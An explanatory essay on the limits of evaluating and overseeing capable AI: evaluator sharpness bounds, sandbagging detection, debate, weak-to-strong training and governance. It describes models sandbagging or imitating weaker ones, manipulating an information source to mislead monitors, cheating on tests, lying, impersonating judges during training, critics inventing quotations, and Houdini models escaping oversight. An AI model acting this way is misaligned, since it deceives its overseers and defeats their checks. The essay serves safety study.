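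Testers can reduce this kind of under-elicitation by working harder. More effort spent on the model does not change Mahran's bound, which is a reason to spend some of that effort on the evaluator. Barnett and Thiergart also distinguish two risks that the bound affects differently: misuse by people and a misaligned model acting on its own. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do. A misaligned model might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out, and it might also not cooperate with a test.

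### When a second evaluator helps

Two evaluators together can separate any two inputs that either can separate alone. Evaluator D in the table groups the inputs differently from A. If A reports "3 or 4" and D reports "2 or 3", the input must be 3. The same reasoning works for the other five inputs, so A and D together separate all six, although neither can alone. Adding copies of A would not help, and neither would adding an evaluator with C's groups, since A already separates everything that C does.

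According to Mahran, a new evaluator increases what the group can separate if and only if it separates at least one pair of inputs that no existing member separates. It need not be sharp itself. An evaluator that could only tell odd numbers from even ones would sort the inputs into two groups, compared with A's three, yet together with A it would also identify every input. This matters for the most capable systems, because perhaps no single evaluator is sharp enough for them, but a varied group could be sharper than any of its members.

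The condition concerns what evaluators can notice, so it does not settle how much a second opinion helps in practice. Asking the same AI judge five times may still cancel out some random error, which the theory doesn't model. Finding out whether two different AI judges miss the same things requires measurement.

A sharper panel does not reveal a pretence either. If B still behaves as A's equal after D joins, and replies 1 to input 2, it now fails because the panel can tell 1 from 2. But a model that really had A's groups would fail in the same way, so the higher standard does not show whether B is weak or pretending to be.

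Evaluators can also combine several sources of information about one model, such as its answers, its written reasoning (the step-by-step text it produces before answering) and a log of its actions on the computer. Mahran works out how much a model could hide if it controlled one of these sources. Suppose two instruments, A and D, report on what the model is doing, and the model can set D's reading to any value. If the true situation is 1, A reads "1 or 2". If the model makes D read "2 or 3", only situation 2 fits both readings, so anyone who combines them reaches the wrong conclusion. If it makes D read "6", no situation fits both readings, and the evaluator can tell that something has been manipulated.

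The model can therefore hide a distinction only if no other source shows it, as long as someone compares the sources and the model cannot affect the others. A log the model cannot alter adds an independent source, but a longer explanation in the same text as its reasoning does not, because the model writes that text itself.

### Blind spots and false alarms

Asking a model which inputs it cannot distinguish is not much use. C cannot tell input 2 from input 3, so any report it makes is the same for both and cannot show that they differ. C might notice the difference if someone presented the two side by side, because the pair would be a new input. Otherwise, C can learn that it confuses them only from an agent that can tell them apart.

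A model might also report strategically. If C claims to separate 2 and 3, a test on both inputs can refute the claim. But if B falsely claims not to separate them, it can reply as though the claim were true, and no behavioural test will show that it is false. A model's statement that it can't do something therefore adds nothing to what testing would establish.

The evaluator also cannot distinguish some cases, and it cannot detect this from its own observations. A, for example, cannot tell that it is merging 1 and 2. When an evaluator is too coarse for the task, a pass looks the same to it as a pass from an adequate evaluator.

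White-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity, can have the same limitation. Researchers often use a probe, a small program that converts the model's internal state into a simpler reading, such as a score for whether the model is being deceptive. If the readings for two inputs differ, the internal states also differ. If the readings match, the states may be the same or may differ in a way the probe does not detect. A reading that shows no deception proves there is none only if the probe preserves all the information in the internal state. A probe that loses information can still be useful, because it may distinguish two inputs to which the model gives identical replies. How well such probes work on real models is an empirical question.

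Mahran also warns about tests for sandbagging, which is when a model hides an ability by underperforming. If A treated every failure on the echo test as a sign of sandbagging, it would flag C, which is honest but weak, and clear B, which is concealing three distinctions. If A tries every input, it flags every honest model that merges something A separates, and it never flags a model that successfully poses as A's equal. Researchers could miss this problem if they tried a detector only on concealing models, since some of those will make mistakes and get caught. Mahran proposes also testing the detector on honest models that are as weak as the concealing ones appear to be, and counting how often it flags them.

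This detector is cruder than any a careful auditor would use. An auditor would look at how a model fails as well as whether it fails, and might compare it with other models of the same size. But accusing the wrong models is a real danger. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute in which testers at first flagged all three honest models and missed a concealing one, mostly because the honest models behaved oddly. The testers did somewhat better once they could train the models.

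### The evaluator's own limit

If developers use a sharper evaluator, somebody has to establish that it is sharp enough. Mahran argues that a coarser agent cannot do this. Suppose the sharper evaluator, D, gives different verdicts on inputs 1 and 2, which look identical to the coarser agent, A. A learns that D has detected a difference, but cannot tell whether D's verdicts are correct. Certifying D would take an evaluator at least as sharp as D on the pairs of inputs that matter, and then someone would have to certify that evaluator.

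Yampolskiy's regress depends on the possibility that a checker has made a mistake, but Mahran's applies even to a checker that never makes one, because it can still be too coarse. If the number of inputs is finite, the chain of ever sharper evaluators ends with one that separates everything, but no agent in the theory can confirm that it has reached that evaluator.

People can partly get around this limit. Someone who inserts an error into a long proof knows that the two versions differ, even if they could never have found that error in somebody else's work. A developer can use such pairs to check whether an evaluator notices the difference. In Mahran's terms, the record of the insertion is another source of information, and it does not depend on anyone's ability to read the proof. But this method tests only for the kinds of error that people know how to insert, so an evaluator that passes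 may still miss others, especially the unfamiliar mistakes an AI system might make.

### Assumptions and evidence

The theory assumes that agents have no memory between tests and always give the same reply to the same input. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and agents that keep notes carry information from one task to the next. Mahran addresses the randomness but not the memory. If C replies to inputs 2 and 3 at random, choosing 1 half the time and 3 half the time, it passes on both with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, and no other random strategy does better. C can therefore escape detection in a single round, but if A tries each input five times, the chance that C passes all ten tests is at most 1 in 1,024. A real model may also tell two inputs apart only most of the time, and whether the results extend to that case is an open question.

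Detection from below also requires the evaluator to try both of the inputs that a model merges. An evaluator can easily try all the inputs when there are six, but it can't try every prompt a language model could receive. The theory doesn't estimate how many tests are needed. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) addresses a related problem, a model that behaves badly only when a rare trigger is present. If one input in a million contains the trigger, 100,000 random tests will probably miss it. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no evaluator that sees only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk under such conditions, even if it chooses each test based on earlier results.

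Agarwal's problem is that a finite set of tests cannot tell an aligned system from a misaligned one. Santos-Grueiro (2026) shows in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that this problem also arises for models that respond to signs of being tested. Both results depend on inputs that nobody tried. Mahran's bound would hold even if the evaluator could try every input, though in practice an evaluator faces both limits at once.

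A more serious weakness is that the theory concerns discrimination, not competence. Competence requires discrimination, since a system that cannot tell apart two X-rays with different diagnoses will get at least one of them wrong. But a system might distinguish every X-ray in a hospital's archive and diagnose none of them. Mahran counts copying as discrimination, so a program that repeats its input word for word distinguishes all inputs and passes the echo test perfectly. Language models can generally repeat a prompt of moderate length, so the echo test establishes a real but nearly worthless floor for them.

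The missing ceiling matters more, but on that point the theorem shows only that a suitable way of replying exists, not that a real model could find it or carry it out. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a stronger one must predict how the weaker one would answer every question, including which mistakes it would make. No behavioural evaluator, however sharp, could detect a perfect imitation, but that is almost true by definition, since identical replies give identical evidence. How worrying the result is depends on how closely real models can imitate weaker ones.

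In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models pass as weaker ones. They gave Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoning questions with four possible answers, on which both normally scored about 97 percent. The models scored as well as before when told to perform at 80 percent of their ability, but scored only 22 and 13 percent, respectively, when told to perform at 40 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent. An auditor would probably not mistake either result for that of a slightly weaker model.

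Training worked better than instructions. Gan and colleagues trained a small open model to imitate a weaker relative and could then set its score on new questions to within 1.9 points of a target. The weaker model's pattern of errors was harder to imitate. When they pushed the score very low, up to 97 percent of the new mistakes fell on a single answer letter, while no ordinary model in the comparison gave any one letter even 30 percent of the time. In tasks that required calling software tools, the mistakes looked much more like those of a weaker model. An adversary who knew that evaluators test for a bias toward one letter could also cancel that bias.

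These results count against the idea that today's models can simply decide to pass as weaker ones, at least when asked to. They also fit Mahran's account of how auditors catch an imperfect imitation. The score alone would not have revealed the bias towards one letter, but an auditor could have found it by counting letters. As Mahran points out, this would show that the model differs from an ordinary weak model, but would not prove that it is hiding anything. The theorem covers only tests on an unchanged model, so it does not rule out retraining the model or disturbing its internal settings to see whether hidden abilities appear.

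### The good regulator argument

A post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often publish, raises a related worry from control theory. *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* begins with a much-cited result from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that controls an outcome, as a thermostat controls room temperature. Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

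The post treats an evaluator as a regulator that should output "pass" when an AI system has some property and "fail" when it does not. As AI systems become more complicated, the evaluator would need a richer model of them. Coding benchmarks already reproduce parts of a programmer's working environment. The post suggests that a test of honesty would need something like a model of how the AI system stores beliefs and acts on them.

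Conant and Ashby proved much less than their title suggests. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, another post on the forum, explains the proof. A regulator counts as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, so a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would qualify. Suppose that in some state of the system the regulator sometimes produces outcome x and sometimes outcome y. It could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. A good regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state, and if it also avoids needless randomness, the system's state determines its action.

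A regulator that takes the same action in every state can satisfy the good regulator theorem, though it would not ordinarily be called a model of anything. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and whether an evaluator can see an AI system's state that well is in doubt. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside them, and it offers a replacement theorem.

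*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. The regulator receives information in stages, must store as little of it as it can, and learns only later which of many decisions it has to make. Since it cannot know in advance what will matter, it does best by storing everything relevant to any of those decisions, which amounts to a full set of probabilities for the system's state. An evaluator who studies an AI system before knowing what anyone will ask about it is in roughly this position, whereas one with a single fixed question can ignore everything that does not affect the answer.

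A commenter under the original post doubts that the theorem has any bearing on evaluation. The commenter argues that hidden properties are hard to measure in every science, and that the solution is to measure simple things and check the measurements thoroughly. The commenter also expects tests of ability to remain manageable, because many skills are easy to verify and sandbagging is solvable. The point about other sciences is fair, since nothing in Conant and Ashby's proof makes AI a special case. But Mahran's theory gives a reason to qualify the claim about sandbagging. Testers can solve it when a model's imitation is imperfect or when they are free to alter the model, but they cannot solve it by observation alone when the imitation is exact.

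Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, connect the two lines of thought. They read Conant and Ashby's "model" as a partition that separates any two situations calling for different responses. On this reading, an adequate evaluator must distinguish cases that deserve different verdicts but can merge those that deserve the same one. It may therefore be far simpler than the system it evaluates, and it doesn't need an ever richer model. The need to make these distinctions is close to Mahran's requirement.

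They tested the idea on AI judges by changing only what each judge could see. In one case, a system was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer, although one gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The same judge flagged the error when it also saw the passages.

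In a larger comparison, Kumar and colleagues scored three judges on a scale where 50 percent is chance. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The best judge scored 58.7 percent without the source documents, while the worst scored 77.5 percent with them, so a better judge could not make up for the missing information. But in a separate experiment, a judge that saw only the most relevant 11 percent of the source found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the whole source. This supports the view that an evaluator needs the right distinctions more than a complete picture.

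Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions before running their experiments and tested 81. Fifty went in the expected direction, but only 32 met the numerical standard they had set, and most of the quantitative predictions from the theory failed. The experiments are good evidence that a judge misses what it has no means of noticing, but they do little to show that anyone can yet calculate how much it will miss. The missing information was also easy to supply, because it was in documents that someone could give the judge. But a reviewer who cannot follow an argument in advanced physics may already have every relevant document and still be unable to tell a sound step from a false one.

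## The case that oversight can be extended step by step

Supporters of step-by-step oversight accept that people will be unable to judge the hardest outputs of AI systems unaided. But they think that, with the right help, a person could still tell whether those outputs are acceptable by breaking the judgement into pieces and judging each one. For example, a reviewer who cannot follow an argument in advanced physics may still be able to check one line of it if somebody points to the line that matters.

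Researchers call methods of this kind scalable oversight. The help usually comes from other AI systems, so the methods still rely on AI judges. Researchers try to arrange the work so that a person, or a system that people already trust, can settle a large question by making a much smaller judgement.

### Evaluation and generation

The approach rests on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, gives the example of a bug in a large body of code. A programmer may never find it alone, but can confirm it quickly once someone names the faulty line and an input that triggers it. Spectators can likewise tell who won a match that they could not have won themselves. Leike grants that there are exceptions, such as ciphers that are easier to write than to break. In an interview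 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he applied the principle to "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. How many of those tasks it covers is an empirical question.

Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks reliably on their own. They can evaluate level-two tasks with an assistant that has learned only level-one tasks, level-three tasks with a level-two assistant, and so on. Reporting a bug is a level-one task, because a person can confirm the report. Writing a whole codebase is a level-two task, because a person needs a bug-reporting assistant to judge the code.

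A confirmed bug proves that the code is faulty, but an assistant that reports no bugs may have missed some. Leike concedes that it will quickly become hard for people to know when to trust the assistant. A model might even learn to recognise a task's level better than its supervisors can, and then behave badly on the tasks they cannot check.

### Recursive reward modelling

In ordinary reward modelling, people rate a sample of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers use those predictions as the reward in training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) turns this into a repeating procedure. Developers train a first agent, A₁, on ratings that people give unaided. A₁ then helps people rate the outputs of A₂, A₂ helps them rate A₃'s, and so on.

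Suppose developers want an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train an agent to do it in the ordinary way. The list of jobs has to be complete, though. If nobody checks for plagiarism, training may reward a well-paced novel copied from somewhere else.

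The paper compares the hope behind this procedure to mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that each case implies the next. If A₁ is aligned, and each aligned agent helps people train another aligned agent, then the whole series is aligned. But the comparison holds only if errors stay within bounds, and the paper leaves open whether one agent's small mistakes become larger mistakes in the next.

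Paul Christiano, who helped develop several of these methods, described how they might apply to a system that plans and acts. People would pick some of the planner's decisions at random and evaluate them with the help of AI supervisors. If the planner proposes an action that it knows people would reject on reflection, the evaluation should predictably give that action a low reward. Training should then favour a planner that tries to choose acceptable actions.

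The supervisor must know at least as much as the planner, so Christiano would build both on the same underlying model and give them the same data. In principle, the supervisor can then use whatever allows the planner to foresee a plan's consequences. Much of Christiano's research concerns cases where this fails because the supervisor's answers leave out something the planner implicitly knows. Christiano also recognises that better evaluation would not remove the danger that a planner behaves well in training only because this serves some other aim, then later pursues that aim in unfamiliar circumstances.

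Christiano's design gives up some of the supervisor's independence in exchange for better knowledge of the plan.

### Progress on present models

Leike (2026) argues in a January post, *Alignment is not solved*, that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Some models from early 2025 behaved worse after heavy reinforcement learning. For instance, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Anthropic tracks such problems with automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's new models improved markedly on this measure between May and November 2025, and Leike credits fairly simple changes to the training data and rewards.

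Leike leaves the question open for stronger systems. He writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they cannot, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 studying how to oversee tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement errs systematically, but it made little progress.

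The post therefore sets a more modest target. People would build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, check its work while they can still follow it, and leave the harder problem of supervising a superintelligence to that researcher. The first step of oversight would then come where human judgement is strongest. However, these easy conditions may not last. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of misalignment risk, and its November models can solve open problems in physics.

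### Weak-to-strong training

Recursive reward modelling is meant to improve the supervisor, whereas in weak-to-strong training developers accept a weak supervisor and rely on the model to outperform it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong training in 2023. Researchers have a small model label a set of examples, some of them wrongly, and train a larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for humans supervising a system more capable than they are.

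Researchers usually report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose the teacher scores 60 percent, and the student, a larger model, would score 80 percent if it were trained on correct answers. If the student scores 72 percent after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60 percent of the gap.

A student can beat its teacher because it may already know how to do the task, in which case the teacher's labels only have to indicate which of its abilities people want. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows mathematically how a strong model can learn a target task from a weak teacher while keeping knowledge the teacher never had. *DC-W2S* (2026) likewise attributes the effect to the student's better internal representations. But earlier experiments found that training has to stop early, before the student begins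 to copy the teacher's errors.

Recent results show the promise and the limits of the method. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still fall short of models trained on correct answers, and that confident wrong labels can do severe damage when the data change. It proposes teaching the student when to trust its teacher. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on a kind of data they had not been trained on. Learning from weak labels instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 1.15 percentage points with the basic method, 2.83 with the worst and 0.23 with the best.

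A loss of 0.23 points would hardly matter in practice. But the researchers could measure it and choose the best method because they had the correct answers. Nobody would have those answers for a task beyond human ability. A strong student might also learn to predict its teacher's labels, including the teacher's consistent mistakes, and more labels from the same teacher would not correct those mistakes.

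### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest between two AI systems. Each answers a question, and they take turns making short statements. A human then judges which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's errors.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large software change. One system, Alice, writes the change, and another, Bob, reviews it. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value. Alice defends the function by citing a software library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version of that library. The judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the change.

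To study how much a limited judge can settle through debate, Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If Alice supplies an answer x, H can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. If Bob may respond with y, Alice wins when some x makes H(q, x, y) favour her whatever y Bob chooses. Further exchanges let H settle harder questions. With optimal play and a number of exchanges that grows polynomially with the question's length, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

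A judge can settle a dispute about a computation that is too long for the judge to repeat. Suppose Alice states the result of a computation of 1,048,576 steps, and Bob says it is wrong. The judge knows the starting state and can carry out one step, but has no time for a million. Alice must give the state after 524,288 steps. If her result is false, then either this midpoint is false or the result does not follow from it. Bob names the half he says contains an error, Alice states the midpoint of that half, and they continue. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, only one step remains after 20 halvings, with Alice's claims about the states before and after it. The judge carries out that step and compares the outcome with Alice's claim. If Alice's original result was true, she can give the true state every time, and Bob will never find a false step.

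The judge can tell whether this step is correct, even if they could not have told the true computation from a false one. In Mahran's terms, the debate has replaced a difference the judge cannot perceive with a perceptible one.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Suppose the computation is a circuit with 1,048,576 logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output she got wrong. The judge reads 23 bits of a transcript of more than a million bits, 20 for the name of the gate and three for its inputs and output.

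These guarantees depend on conditions that a real debate might not meet. Bob must know where the error is, which in the halving example means he can run the computation himself. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies he cannot refute, although developers can reduce this risk by using the same model for both. The steps must also be deterministic. In a weather simulation with random disturbances, Alice could choose disturbances that each look ordinary but together produce an extremely unlikely storm. Finally, the judge must get the last step right, and training must produce near-optimal play without the debaters learning to collude.

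Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can establish whether this is true in a particular setting.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is false, but neither can find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose without prompting in experiments.

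Let x be the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long. Alice, debating Bob in front of a judge, claims that x is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. To say which, he would have to find the factor, and no published method can do that in a practical amount of time. If he guesses, he will probably choose a range about which Alice is right. The judge could run the fast test too, but a debate about physics or software may have no equivalent test, and then the judge would only see Bob repeatedly failing to find a mistake.

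In prover-estimator debate, described in a 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob assigns probabilities to them instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, and after a fixed number of rounds human judgement settles the last claim. Alice's reward depends on the size of the errors she correctly identifies in Bob's probabilities.

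Bob can now say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that he doesn't know which. He gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true and her overall claim no chance. To earn much, Alice would have to show that one of his probabilities is badly wrong. But she doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

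The main theorem shows that Bob can hold down the average reward of a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can secure a positive reward against any opponent, but only if she can answer every smaller question her argument raises and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, so the chance of that happening is at most 4ε, and ρ is 4.

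This protocol is poorly suited to long exact computations, because one wrong step ruins the result. When Alice halves a computation, she claims that both halves are correct, so ρ is 2. The theorem guarantees her a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate of d rounds. For 20 rounds that is 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth. Bob's estimates would have to be accurate to within a smaller margin than that, and the theorem allows him far more work to achieve this than it would take to check all 1,048,576 steps.

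The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, including true ones, because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail. Their original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which they corrected in the July 2026 version. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a separate concern that honest debaters who follow the rules may still reveal information in the transcript that they should have withheld.

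### Experiments on debate

The 2018 paper included a small experiment in which two programs argued about which digit an image showed, revealing six of its pixels between them. Debate raised an automatic judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Later studies with language models and human debaters had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, and helped less reliably when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A reviewer who has every document but still cannot follow the argument is closer to the second situation.

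Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 human judges in total. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among judges who heard both sides, but did not improve among those who heard only one.

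This is encouraging, but debate only took people from below the 50 percent that guessing would give to slightly above it. Among people, groups using a weighted vote did best, at 65.3 percent. AI judges, which the later steps in a chain of oversight would depend on, gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

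In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when AI judges benefit from debate. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with having the stronger model defend its answer without a critic. The last column of the table shows the change in a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

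| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone solves | Judge alone solves | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
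| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The gap in solving ability does not explain these results, since the last pair had a wider gap than the pair of larger Qwen models. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the need for the judge to check objections is a difficulty for the approach, because a judge can test a counterexample to a program, but an objection in theoretical physics may be as hard to check as the original claim.

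Developers would use debate mainly to train models, which puts more strain on the judge because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

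When a critic trained alongside the model, this behaviour did not take hold, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent when the model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the first and last figures. The gain is small, but the stability may matter more, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

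The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer and won nearly every time, until Kenton and colleagues imposed a word limit. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Lying was easier in these runs than was hoped in the original proposal. Adding a round in which the first model could reply undid much of the damage. Even so, Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict the debaters.

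### Reliability along a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games against each other, with a "Guard" trying to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" trying to defeat it. They gave each model Elo ratings, the measure of playing strength used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). A Guard wins 50 percent of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9 percent of the time when it is rated 400 points lower.

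Engels and colleagues took each model's general ability from a public ranking based on users' votes. A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability. They estimated that a Guard facing a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability would succeed 13.5 percent of the time in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0 percent when looking for a backdoor in code, and 9.4 percent in a simulated escape from an AI company. It would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, where a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time.

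These figures already assume the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but oversight has to succeed at every step, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities. In some hypothetical games, intermediate steps raised the chance of success from about 5 to about 95 percent. In games that favour the Houdini even when both players have the same general ability, extra steps only added chances to fail.

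The percentages are poor forecasts for current systems because the models date from early 2025 or before, the games were simple, and the Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to. But in any chain of independent steps, the success rates multiply. If each of ten steps works 95 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 60 percent of the time. For the chain to work 99 percent of the time, each step has to work about 99.9 percent of the time.

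To refute the argument that very capable systems cannot be governed, supporters of this approach must show that each step preserves reliability. Each system that people approve with its predecessor's help must be reliable enough to help them judge its successor, including on work they could not have checked themselves.

They must also show that errors do not accumulate along the chain. Multiplying the probabilities treats the steps as independent, but a flawed assistant helps train the next one, which may inherit the flaw and then miss it in its own successor. A stronger model might instead catch mistakes that earlier ones missed, and errors would then shrink. The experiments so far cannot settle which would happen, because they test one link at a time, mostly on tasks whose answers the researchers already knew.

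## The case for governing without judging each output

Parliaments give central banks control of interest rates, although few members could check a bank's economic models. They set an inflation target, question the bank's governor and appoint someone else if they are dissatisfied. Some writers on AI want to govern powerful systems similarly. They accept that someone must be able to tell whether a system meets the conditions for its use, but argue that this doesn't require judging its output, because the conditions can concern something simpler. For example, a network engineer can enforce a rule against connecting a system to the internet without understanding any of the physics it produces.

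Institutions can govern people whose work they cannot fully assess. They can limit what those people may do, have someone else judge their conduct, make someone pay for any harm, and keep the power to stop them. All of these require less understanding than checking the work itself, but they still require some.

### What overseers can do without following the reasoning

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume overseers and those they oversee think in roughly comparable ways, which Rost calls cognitive comparability. Lawmakers, for example, can see much of what a central bank does, demand reasons for it and impose consequences. If the bank explains itself badly, they can still question or replace its governor, so a weakness in one check need not spread to the others. But all these checks depend on the lawmakers being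 able to evaluate the bank's performance. Rost expects such checks to fail together when an AI system is so far beyond its overseers that they cannot evaluate it.

That paper is about a hypothetical AI system with a formal share of public authority, and some of its pessimism comes from that role. People can reasonably demand that whoever rules them give reasons they can understand, but they don't usually demand this of a product. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates existing arrangements for governing technology on six requirements from political theory.

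| Requirement | What it demands | Must people follow the system's reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons that those bound by a decision can assess | Yes |
| Non-domination | A practical way for affected people to contest decisions | Yes, enough to know what to contest |
| Accountability | Information, a duty to justify conduct, and consequences | Partly, because consequences need only authority |
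| Corrigibility | The power to correct, restrict or shut down the system | No |
| Institutional resilience | Backups that limit the damage when one part fails | No |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions at the lowest level that can make them effectively | Unclear, because the cases vary too little |

A regulator can order a company to shut down a system without knowing how it works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and Rost rates the FDA's corrigibility as strong because it can recall them. The FDA also lets manufacturers specify planned changes to a device in advance, so that only changes outside the plan need a new review. Rost gives the UK AI Security Institute the lowest rating, although its staff specialise in testing the most capable models, because it lacks the legal authority to make a company change a model or to block its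 release.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors also don't have to be as capable as the engineers who built a nuclear plant, because they can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Rost points out that nobody can count an AI system's abilities in this way, so a similar agency for AI would lack the measurements that make nuclear inspection work.

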